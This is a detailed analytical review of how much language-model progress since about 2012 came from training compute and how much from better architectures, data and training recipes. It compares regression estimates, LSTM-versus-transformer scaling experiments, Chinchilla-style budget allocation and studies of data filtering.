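$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \text{constant} + 0.79\,\log_{10} C + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{residual}$$

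where $y$ is the score, corrected for guessing, and $C$ is training compute. The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer term captures advantages that one company keeps to itself, the "secret sauce" of the title, and the residual is whatever remains for a particular model. The period term rises by 0.69 between the first and last of three periods. Dividing by 0.79 turns this into compute, and $10^{0.69/0.79}$ is 7.5, the compute-equivalent gain from shared methods.

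Compute at the top grew much more, rising about 5,000-fold from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. In the fitted formula, compute accounts for 77 percent of Llama 2's score and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. It accounts for more than all of the improvement from one score to the other, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the formula would predict for an OpenAI model with that much compute.

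But the 5,000 figure depends on an outside guess at GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI never published. Mertens and colleagues took their inputs from the website LifeArchitect.ai, whose figures they call very uncertain, and got about $4\times10^{27}$ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. When they repeated the analysis without such guesses, the best late model was DeepSeek-V3, with 80 times Llama 2's compute. Compute's contribution was then about twice that of shared methods, down from four times and closer to the margin in Ho and colleagues' study. The parts listed for this second comparison don't add up to the change in score, so the exact split is doubtful.

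The gain of 7.5 is also less robust than it looks. All of it came between the first and second periods, with no further gain in the third. For the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives only 2.2, which is not statistically distinguishable from no gain. The gain on a mathematics test was 11. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute those models use when answering.

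Mertens and colleagues cannot measure the transformer's contribution from their sample, because almost every new language model was a transformer by late 2022, and an advantage that all the models share becomes part of the formula's constant. They give the transformer as an example of shared progress, but it came out five years before their data begin, so the gain of 7.5 does not include it. The "88 percent compute" figure comes from comparing transformers with each other, so it is not evidence against the transformer's importance.

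### Whitfill's objection

Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. In reality, methods differ, and each developer chooses how much compute and data to use after seeing how well its methods work. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can badly distort the estimates.

If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, their models do well for both reasons. Of these, only the amount of data appears in the formula, so the fit overestimates the effect of data, $\beta$, and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress, $\beta_y/\beta$. The bias can also go the other way. A company with better methods may already be ahead with a modest data set and see no reason to pay for a bigger one, while a weaker rival buys more data to compensate. Large data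 sets then look less useful than they are, so $\beta$ comes out too low, the fit attributes the missing improvement to the passage of time, and progress looks faster than it was.

Nobody knows which pattern dominates, but Whitfill finds a clue in two estimates of $\beta$. Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04, while other researchers found about 0.37 in experiments that kept the methods fixed and varied only scale. If selection explains the whole difference, Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had noticed the discrepancy and attributed it to the range of their data. About 80 percent of their models with known compute lie between $4\times10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP, where steep and shallow curves are hard to tell apart.

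Whitfill also ran a simulation using the real dates and data sizes from Ho and colleagues' collection, and set the true rate of progress at 45 percent a year. The regression estimated 16.5 percent a year when the correlation between method quality and data size was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was minus 0.5. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much developers differ.

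Dividing the growth rate by nine would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold over nine years and raise compute's share to roughly 93 percent. So small a gain is hard to believe, because it would have to cover the transformer and every other improvement in methods and data. Hernandez and Brown, who retrained the networks themselves, found a 44-fold gain for images in seven years. But dividing the rate by even two or three would still matter, and would strengthen the case for compute.

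In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho accepted the criticism, calling the assumption of equal quality across laboratories "clearly false" and Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that compute needs fall several-fold a year, partly because different approaches give similar estimates. As a separate check, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that used the same amount of training compute and did much better on a standard test. This suggests a gain of two- to fivefold a year. The comparison is persuasive, though limited. The similarity of the estimates is weaker evidence, because the approaches draw on many of the same models and share the same selection problem.

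Mertens and colleagues' developer terms remove the part of the bias that comes from lasting differences between companies, but they can't remove bias that arises within a company. If a developer tries several training recipes and gives a large compute budget only to the best one, the regression will attribute some of the recipe's effect to compute.

### Why the yearly estimates run from 1.1 to 300

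Converted to gains per year, the central estimates differ by a factor of about twelve, and the intervals are far wider:

| Study | Design | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | Least compute | 1.7 | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | One equation | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, language | One equation | 3 | 1.5 to 64 after a later update |
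| Mertens and colleagues, language | One equation | About 3 | None given |
| Rosetta Stone, main method | One equation | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Rosetta Stone, direct observation | Least compute | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, overall judgement | Least compute | 20 | 2 to 200 |

Ho's chart of the language estimates has error bars from about 1.1 to 300. They are this wide partly because moderate uncertainty about a slope becomes enormous uncertainty about a yearly factor. A halving time of 22.5 months gives a yearly factor of 1.4, while one of 1.7 months gives 133.

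The data are also thin. A model is useful only if researchers know its compute, its date and its score on a test that other models took. Companies often keep the compute secret, and tests stop being informative once most models do well on them. Least-compute studies are the most affected, because two unusual models can determine the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and around a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million. Estimates also vary in less extreme cases, which are harder to dismiss. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues tracked the least compute needed to match each of three older models and got halving times of 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months.

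Mertens and colleagues' data show how much the result depends on the study's design. They found a gain of 7.5 from methods shared across the field, but the least compute needed for a score of 15 percent fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold once they included small ones. That minimum always belongs to an exceptionally efficient model, and searching more models makes it more likely that an extreme one turns up. Developers differed in efficiency by up to 61 times, and even within one company the models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

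Ho and colleagues' 2024 study covers only pre-training, while some newer estimates include part of the gains from post-training. Developers may also tune models to the tests, which inflates measured progress, though Ho doubts that this affects the results much. He suspects that much of the measured gain came from better data. He also suspects that some came from applying a few methods at ever larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue from experiments.

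Ho's current best guess is that methods, including post-training, bring a tenfold gain per year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. If compute grows fivefold a year, it accounts for 80 percent of the growth in effective compute when methods bring a 1.5-fold gain, 59 percent when they bring a threefold gain, and 41 percent when they bring a tenfold gain. The weak claim therefore holds on the 2024 estimate and fails on Ho's current guess, although that guess covers recent years and counts better data as a method.

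## Experiments comparing LSTMs and transformers

Published models differ in so many ways that a regression can hardly isolate the effect of one design. Researchers can estimate it better by training LSTMs and transformers of several sizes on the same text and comparing how fast loss falls with compute. Gundlach and colleagues have probably done this most thoroughly. They conclude that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, and that the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for most of the algorithmic progress in language models up to 2023. But their evidence comes from very small networks. The largest LSTM took about $10^{17}$ FLOP to train, a fifth of AlexNet's total.

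### Earlier tests of how LSTMs scale

LSTMs had scaling laws before transformers did. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that the error of recurrent language models fell along a smooth curve as they added training data. This supports the strong claim a little, because a developer could in principle have planned a large LSTM the way OpenAI later planned large transformers. Hestness's team also reported that better models lowered the curve without making it steeper. If that were true of the transformer, its compute-equivalent gain would be roughly constant across scales, but the team couldn't test this because all their language models were recurrent.

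Kaplan and colleagues trained both LSTMs and transformers, and the LSTMs were worse at predicting the later tokens in 1,024-token passages. But their comparison matched models by number of parameters instead of compute, so it doesn't show how many times more compute an LSTM would need to perform as well as a transformer (the compute-equivalent gain).

In 2021 Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol fitted scaling laws to acoustic models, which process sound recordings. Sanderson and colleagues cite their study for the finding that LSTMs are more efficient than transformers at small scale, which points to a crossover between the designs as scale increases. The curves that Gundlach's team fitted to text also cross, but well below the sizes the team trained.

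Sanderson and colleagues estimated the transformer's own gain in compute efficiency at 20 to 50 times, but they trained no LSTMs. They calculated the gain from the training compute published in the 2017 transformer paper. The base transformer took $3.3\times10^{18}$ FLOP against $7.7\times10^{19}$ for the best earlier system, a factor of 23, and the big one took $2.3\times10^{19}$ against $1.2\times10^{21}$, a factor of 52. In both cases the earlier system was an ensemble of convolutional networks. Training several networks and averaging them takes several times as much compute as training one, usually for a modest improvement. Against the best single LSTM, the same published figures imply a gain of five or six times.

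### The matched comparison

Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models. The first is a transformer with components common by 2023. The second, which they call the "retro" transformer, reverts four of these components to resemble the 2017 design. The third is a one-layer LSTM that follows a strong 2017 recipe by Gábor Melis and colleagues. They trained all three on C4, a large filtered collection of web pages, using the same 50,257-token vocabulary and passages of 128 tokens. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

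The team tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for each family. They tried eight learning rates in short runs at eleven widths, then fitted a curve that predicts the best rate for a model of any size. They took most other settings from published recipes but checked two for the LSTM. Dropout, which Melis had recommended, raised a small LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5. A second layer made the LSTM worse at every size.

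For each family they then fitted a curve through the best results at each amount of compute:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The fits gave these values:

| Family | Exponent $\alpha$ | Coefficient $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so several years of refinements hardly changed how fast the loss falls with compute. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer changed it considerably, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The modern transformer's exponent agrees with an independent study by Tomer Porian and colleagues, who found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. The LSTM's exponent lacks similar support because Gundlach's team found very little research on how LSTMs scale.

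### Small gains and a growing one

The team measured the effect of each refinement with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They reverted one component at a time, retuned the learning rate, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. These are poor language models, since a model with that loss is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely words.

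| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Training with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the encoding of 2017 | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer non-linearity, instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler kind of normalisation, instead of layer normalisation | 1.09 |
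| A different schedule for the learning rate | Less than 1.05 |

No single change doubled efficiency, and the combined gain was smaller than the product of the individual gains. Multiplying the gains from the components that the retro transformer lacks predicts that the modern one should be 3.55 times as efficient, but on the fitted curves it was only 1.33 times as efficient. From LSTM to modern transformer, multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold gain, while the experiment found a 7.9-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a design suit each other, so an old part reduces efficiency more in a new design than it did in its original one. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car.

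The size of this shortfall depends on whether one uses fitted curves or individual training runs. Individual runs give 2.7 for the step from retro to modern transformer, not far below 3.55, and 5.9 for the step from the LSTM. Sanderson and colleagues found a smaller shortfall in their own small models. At about 50 million parameters, layer normalisation, rotary encoding and a faster implementation of attention together gave a gain of 3.48, compared with 3.65 for the product of their separate gains. In a model about twice the size, the combined gain fell to 1.80. Sanderson and colleagues had classed all three as equally useful at every scale, so this drop is a reason not to assume that small gains persist in large models.

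A decade of better methods therefore produces a surprisingly small gain for tiny models. Gundlach and colleagues multiply the measured factor of 7.9 by rough estimates from the literature of 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, which gives 76. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000 from published models, about 290 times as much.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, which could account for the gap. To reach a loss of 5.3, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer, and at a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating the curves to the size of 2017 training runs gives a factor of about 77.

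### The Chinchilla correction

One other change in the study also brings a larger gain at larger scale. It divides the compute budget differently between model size and data, and requires no new network design. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about five times as large and use only about twice as much text. Under DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla rule, model size and data grow at about the same rate.

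The formulas that Gundlach's team used make it possible to see what the older advice cost. With $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, their estimate of the largest runs in 2023, it leads to a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The newer rule leads to about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. According to DeepMind's scaling law, the big model that has read too little ends up with a reducible loss of 0.53. A developer who divides the budget well reaches the same loss with $3.5\times10^{21}$ FLOP, so the correction is worth a factor of

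$$\frac{1.3\times10^{22}}{3.5\times10^{21}} \approx 3.7$$

The same formulas give a gain of only about 1.2 at $10^{20}$ FLOP, because the two rules nearly agree there, and about 7 at $10^{23}$ FLOP. Ho and colleagues estimated that the correction was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of average progress, a similar gain of roughly two- to fourfold at their estimated pace.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, offers two explanations for why the mistake lasted until 2022. The mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and finding it required an expensive series of large runs that divided the budget in different ways. By this account, growth in compute made the correction valuable and also helped to produce it.

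The Chinchilla correction is hard to count as progress since the LSTM, because it corrected advice from 2020 that an LSTM researcher in 2016 had never followed. The experiment already divides the LSTM's compute budget well between model size and training data, because the curve is fitted to the best result at each amount of compute.

### Rebuilding a decade of progress

Gundlach and colleagues multiply these gains to get a total at $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP. Switching from the LSTM to a 2017-style transformer, trained on the older advice about model size, gives a factor of 352. The Chinchilla correction adds a factor of 3.7, and innovations whose gain doesn't depend on scale add a factor of 2.6. The total is about 3,360, equivalent to an improvement of 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. On a log scale, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total and the Chinchilla correction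 for 16 percent.

The figure of 352 understates what the transformer design could do, because the older advice made transformers less efficient. With a well-divided budget, a 2017-style transformer would have been about 1,300 times (352 × 3.7) as efficient as the LSTM. This may be the better figure for comparing the two designs, because the older advice didn't reduce the LSTM's efficiency.

The total has come down since the study first appeared. Forethought reports that the first version gave 21,400, and MIT FutureTech's summary of that version, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes 91 percent of the gains to the two scale-dependent changes. That total was for the larger runs of 2025, at about $2\times10^{23}$ FLOP. Extending the latest curves that far raises the latest total from 3,360 to about 10,000. On a log scale, the later end date therefore explains more than half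 of the difference between the two versions, and revision explains the rest. An intermediate version, which Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, gave 6,930 for the period up to 2023. The share of the gains from scale-dependent changes stayed near 90 percent throughout.

Even the latest total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000. Better data, an error in the exponents, or a long tail of untested innovations could explain the gap. Given how uncertain both figures are, the gap is not much of a disagreement. But the results aren't strong confirmation either, since the experimental total could easily have come out ten times higher or lower.

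The reconstruction does explain how the statistical studies could find steady progress when researchers were inventing little. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a study that assumes constant gains will count the transformer's growing advantage as new progress. If that advantage grew tenfold between the scales of 2018 and 2025, the study would report improvement of about 39 percent a year, even if nobody had changed the algorithms.

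The result therefore depends on the reference model. At 2023 compute levels, a modern transformer has a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The gain is only about tenfold over a 2017-style transformer trained on Kaplan's advice, which is what an ambitious developer might have built in 2020. A forecaster who applies the growth rate measured against LSTMs to next year's transformers is assuming another change as large as the one in 2017. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the combined gain from all improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and the right settings for it, at less than tenfold, though its writer disclaims expertise and calls the post a quick draft.

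### How far the curves can be trusted

The largest LSTMs in the experiment took about $10^{17}$ FLOP to train, five orders of magnitude less than the 2023 run to which the study extrapolates its results. Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, called the extrapolation heroic. He also pointed out that how a gain depends on scale could change at larger scales.

The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. The claim that an LSTM needs 352 times the compute of a transformer trained with $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP is a prediction about an LSTM trained with $4.6\times10^{24}$ FLOP, nearly eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run in the experiment. Even the 29-fold gain probably requires an LSTM trained with more compute than any the team tested. On the fitted curves, an LSTM with $10^{15}$ FLOP used about 4 times as much compute as the transformer that matched it, and one with $10^{17}$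 FLOP used about 14 times as much. The experiment therefore shows the gap growing within the range it tested, but gains in the hundreds and thousands are extrapolations.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the total over an extrapolation this long. The statistical margins are at most 0.001, but they don't include the effects of imperfect tuning. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, while keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. If the LSTM's true exponent were about 0.074 instead of 0.067, the total would be near the bottom of that range. Changing the assumed irreducible loss made much less difference.

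There are several reasons to suspect that a better LSTM would have a better exponent. The LSTMs in the experiment had one layer at every size and grew only in width, while the transformers also grew deeper, to as many as 16 layers. LSTMs with two layers did worse in these tests, but the large LSTM translators of 2016 to 2018 used many layers, with shortcuts between them that made the stack easier to train. In the largest LSTM, the table of 50,257 tokens takes up 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving only 1.2 million for the recurrent network. Training also traced errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, which makes it hard for an LSTM to learn connections over longer distances. Finally, the LSTMs had no attention, which the best recurrent networks had used since 2014.

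Gundlach's team acknowledge that researchers spent years learning to scale transformers, and that a comparable effort on LSTMs might turn up settings that narrow the gap or change the slope. They cite plain gradient descent as a precedent. Researchers long thought it unsuitable for training transformers, until others found settings that made it perform nearly as well as the standard method.

Other features of the experiment favour the LSTM. It was trained with a modern optimiser and learning-rate schedule, which made it a better system than anybody could have trained in 2012. The passages were only 128 tokens long, so the LSTM needed to retain little context, yet a gap still appeared. The experiment also measured arithmetic rather than time, so the results didn't reflect how long the LSTM left chips idle. On a large cluster, that idle time could slow training severely.

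A comparison with other evidence suggests that the choice of LSTM matters enormously:

| Comparison | Compute needed without the transformer, relative to the transformer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, loss of 5.3 | 7.9 times | Experiment |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 compute | 77 times | Extrapolation |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 compute | 352 times | Extrapolation |
| Vaswani and colleagues, best single LSTM translator | 5 to 6 times | Published training costs |
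| Chen and colleagues, improved LSTM translator | 0.8 times in arithmetic (German), 1.7 to 2 times in GPU time | Experiment |
| Ho and colleagues, $10^{22}$ FLOP | 8.4 times | Statistical estimate |

Some of the difference between the extrapolated 77 and the result for the improved LSTM translator comes from the task, since translating single sentences doesn't require remembering much. But the translator also had attention, many layers and layer normalisation, which the LSTM in the scaling experiment lacked. That kind of LSTM was the transformer's real competitor in 2017, but nobody has published a scaling curve for it on ordinary text.

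The statistical estimate of 8.4 is weak evidence against a large gain at scale, because its formula largely ruled one out. The evidence suggests that the transformer's advantage over a plain LSTM grows with compute. The advantage was probably between fivefold and twentyfold in small runs, but its size at the frontier is uncertain by a factor of about a hundred. The advantage over the best recurrent network that people could have built was smaller.

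### A result for both sides

At $10^{16}$ FLOP, all the progress in the reconstruction comes to about 20-fold over a decade, compared with the 32-fold that the study attributes to Moore's law. So researchers with small computers gained less from better methods than from better chips, and only those with very large computers saw gains in the thousands. Using the study's first version, Forethought similarly calculates that if compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP, the gain by 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold.

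This result largely supports the view that compute drove the boom. Most of the measured algorithmic progress would have made little difference without the growth in training runs, and the steady improvements that supposedly accompanied that growth turn out to have been small. MIT FutureTech interprets the result as a sign that compute scaling drives what looks like algorithmic progress.

The same numbers count against the strong claim, though, because nearly three quarters of the progress (in logarithms) came from one change of design. If progress had come from hundreds of small improvements, losing any one of them would hardly have mattered, because others would soon have made up for it. On the fitted curves, a plain LSTM trained with the compute of 2023 ($1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP) would have reached a loss of about 3.2. A modern transformer reaches that loss with roughly $4\times10^{19}$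 FLOP, less than twice the training compute of the big transformer of 2017.

The experiment wasn't designed to test whether developers would have been stuck with plain LSTMs without the transformer. Better recurrent networks exist today, and the evidence on how they scale is separate. The strong claim depends mainly on the slope of the best substitute's scaling curve.

### Mixture-of-experts

The mixture-of-experts design may, like the transformer, have an advantage that grows with scale. A router sends each token to only a few of the model's small expert networks, so the model can have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. Gundlach and colleagues did not test whether the advantage grows with scale, and instead assumed a constant gain of at most a factor of 2, based on published comparisons that disagreed with each other.

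Other estimates are higher:

- Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 7 to 11 times. The lower figure comes from a Google model, the Switch Transformer, that trained about seven times faster than an ordinary transformer with the same arithmetic per token.
- Their upper figure divides the GPU hours of Llama 3.1 405B by those of DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well. The two models differed in much else, including the chips and the data, so this figure is not worth much.
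- Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$. In both, the gain kept growing with compute.

The last two results can't both be right for the same kind of model, since one is larger than the other at a hundredth of the compute. But both are in the same direction, which is what matters here.

The estimates may be low partly because researchers usually compare models that use only some of their parameters on each token with ordinary transformers trained on the same amount of text, which misses part of the gain. In the LessWrong discussion of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a reader draws on a January 2025 paper that trained each kind of model on the amount of data that suited it. By this reader's account, the gain is 3 for a model that uses one eighth of its parameters on each token and 6 for one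 that uses a thirty-second, but these models need three and six times as much text per active parameter as an ordinary transformer.

A larger gain from mixture-of-experts could help close the gap with Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000, but only to the extent that the models behind that figure used the design, and most published language models up to 2023 did not. A larger gain would also mean that algorithmic progress depended more on compute growth than Gundlach's team estimated. FLOP counts somewhat overstate the design's efficiency, because all the experts have to be held in memory even when most are idle. A large mixture-of-experts model therefore needs many chips with fast connections between them, which is another reason why developers with big budgets benefit most.

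Google's mixture-of-experts model of January 2017 was built on LSTM layers, so developers could have kept using the mixture-of-experts design without the transformer. Almost all later experiments with the design used transformers, so we don't know whether its advantage would also have grown with scale in a recurrent network.

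## Experiments and evidence on data and post-training

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their networks on the same collection of web pages, which isolates the effect of network design. But developers also changed the training text and added new phases of training after the first. Studies usually count both changes as "algorithms", though neither requires a better network.

### The case that most progress was data

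In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues for splitting AI progress into compute, algorithms and data. He thinks few algorithmic changes since about 2022 had a large effect, and that better data had a much larger effect than most of them. His main example is Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic (machine-written) mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests. Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the generations. He also points to Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell training data. Each had revenues of about $1 billion, and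 he believes most of that came from big AI developers.

Beren Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence and that his case is "theoretically just vibes". His argument fits some yearly estimates of algorithmic progress better than others. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain is based on loss over fixed texts such as Wikipedia articles, and Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better training data lowers this kind of loss only slightly. In the discussion of Millidge's post, a coauthor of Gundlach's study adds that their results also concern loss, so they cannot show how large an effect data had on what models can do. Data could explain more of the progress in estimates based on test scores. Anson Ho, in his review for Epoch AI, finds Millidge's argument plausible but isn't sure it fits the numbers, because some studies tried to exclude models trained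 on synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

Millidge proposed training models with an old and a new recipe, each on both old and new data and with the same compute, to see whether the change in recipe or in data matters more. He expected the data to matter more.

### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new text

In September 2026 Patel, who had interviewed Amodei about his "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, and Han published a similar test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open recipe for building and training a model and one public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains pages from scrapes of the whole web that a classifier picked as likely to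 improve a model.

They trained all 49 combinations with $3.16\times10^{18}$ FLOP, and measured how performance grew with compute on budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP. Loss isn't useful for comparing models trained on different text, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and changing the recipe gave 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

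The gains from newer text and newer recipes overlap, however. Patel and Han also measured the gain from changing both together, from oldest to newest, and found it was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 for text and 3.7 for recipe would give 44. Once a model has the new text, the new recipe therefore adds a factor of only about 1.25. If the recipe changes first, the new text still adds a factor of 4, so data contributes more in either order. Patel and Han call the two kinds of improvement mostly independent because adding separate effects of recipe and text explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores across the grid, but effects that add in test scores don't necessarily multiply when measured in compute.

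The choice of tests influenced the result. The Pile, which includes medical papers, legal opinions and program code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such material does little to help with everyday multiple-choice questions in English. Patel and Han expect that quite different data would do better on tests of coding or problem solving.

Limited tuning is another weakness of Patel and Han's study. They fitted the learning rate to each recipe but could not search widely over other settings, and they think their error bars understate the uncertainty about the recipes. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) criticises data researchers for comparing text collections under identical settings, when developers would tune the settings to each collection. This criticism partly applies to Patel and Han, because their learning-rate formula varies between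 recipes but not between collections, although they checked at one budget that their rates were close to the best.

Their largest budget was less than half the training compute of the big transformer of 2017, and a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's. They give two reasons why data might matter less in bigger runs. First, bad text crowds out good text in a small model because its capacity is limited, but a large model can absorb both. Second, they think model research mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable at all. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out and chips can slow each other down. Much of the work on normalisation, mixture-of-experts and faster implementations of attention eased these problems, and an experiment with small models would show almost none of that benefit.

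*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) provides some evidence from a larger project, a model with 80 billion parameters. Its developers changed the training text first, then the architecture, then the training settings, keeping each change as they went. The new text improved all 13 of their measures, but because they changed it first, their comparison can't show how much it would have added on top of the new architecture.

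### Filtering helps less at larger scale

Much of the progress in public text collections came from filtering, or discarding most of a web scrape and training on the rest. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple and elsewhere, measured the benefit of filtering with over 500 models trained using roughly $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten standard tests and kept the top tenth. This gave a compute-equivalent gain of 4.7 over the unfiltered text. The gain ranged from 10.4 on easy science questions to 1.8 on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

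These figures support Millidge's claim that matching text to tests raises scores. But on 39 other tests, a larger model trained on the matched text scored 44.2, while a model trained on text chosen by an ordinary filter scored 46.3. Some of the measured progress from data is therefore narrower than the scores suggest.

The best amount of filtering also changed with scale. At $10^{20}$ FLOP it was best to keep only the top 3 percent of the text, and at $10^{23}$, just beyond the tested range, about 30 percent. The fitted formula for the percentage to keep is

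$$F(C) = 4\times10^{-5}\,C^{0.25}$$

Taken literally, the formula reaches 100 percent at about $4\times10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly twice GPT-4's training compute, and filtering would then be pointless. The researchers warn that the formula may fail at extreme scales. The trend was also much slower when they kept model size fixed and trained on more text, which is closer to what developers now do to keep their models cheap to run.

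In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether models might do best with no filtering at all. They trained models of many sizes on small random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, often repeating the same text many times. On the smallest sample, the unfiltered text beat all five filters once models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough. For a model with 15 million parameters, it never beat four of the five. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually helped the 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear in the same document.

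For the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that training on unfiltered text would start to beat training on text passed through a standard filter at about $10^{30}$ FLOP, 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4. The Apple study's formula gives a far lower figure, $4\times10^{25}$. One reason for the gap is that the Apple study's "unfiltered" text had already been cleaned once, while Mohri's team started from the raw archive. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, and neither study covers post-training.

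Developers can also run short of good text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) examines whether repeating a small filtered collection can make up for the text that filtering removes, and finds that this depends on how a developer divides the compute budget. Today's large runs probably still benefit from filtering, but likely by less than the gain of 12 measured at $10^{19}$ FLOP. The benefit of new material, such as worked solutions by paid experts, may shrink less in large runs because it adds information that scraped text lacks, though none of these experiments tested this.

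### Why matching GPT-2 became 600 times cheaper

The same gains appear in the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at about $8 per chip-hour, or $43,000 in total. Seven years later Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with his small open project nanochat. That took three hours on one machine with eight H100 GPUs and cost $73, about 600 times less.

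In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests how the saving might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More computation per dollar | 6 | Epoch AI's trend of 30 percent a year |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Byrnes's guess |
| Faster execution of the same calculations | 2.5 | Byrnes's guess |
| Better data | 8 | Byrnes's guess |

He chose the four factors so that they multiply to 600, and he offers them as a check that his general picture is plausible. Only the first comes from measurements, and it reflects a general trend rather than the price history of these two machines.

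He bases his guess for data on the difference between GPT-2's training text, which came from web pages linked on Reddit, and nanochat's FineWeb-Edu, a carefully selected collection of educational pages. The comparison uses tests of knowledge and reasoning, so educational text should help a great deal. His guess for faster execution may be too high. A reader of the post listed published figures for large training runs between 2019 and 2025, and developers used between 30 and 55 percent of their chips' top speed throughout that period, which is less than a twofold difference.

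Patel and Han measured a joint gain of only 15, although their separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply to about 44, close to the 40 from Byrnes's 8 and 5. With 15 in place of 40, the factors in the table would explain a 225-fold saving instead of a 600-fold one. The two comparisons use different tests and texts, and nanochat uses newer training methods than OLMo-2, so they needn't agree exactly. But the mismatch is still a reason to distrust any breakdown that estimates each factor separately and multiplies the results.

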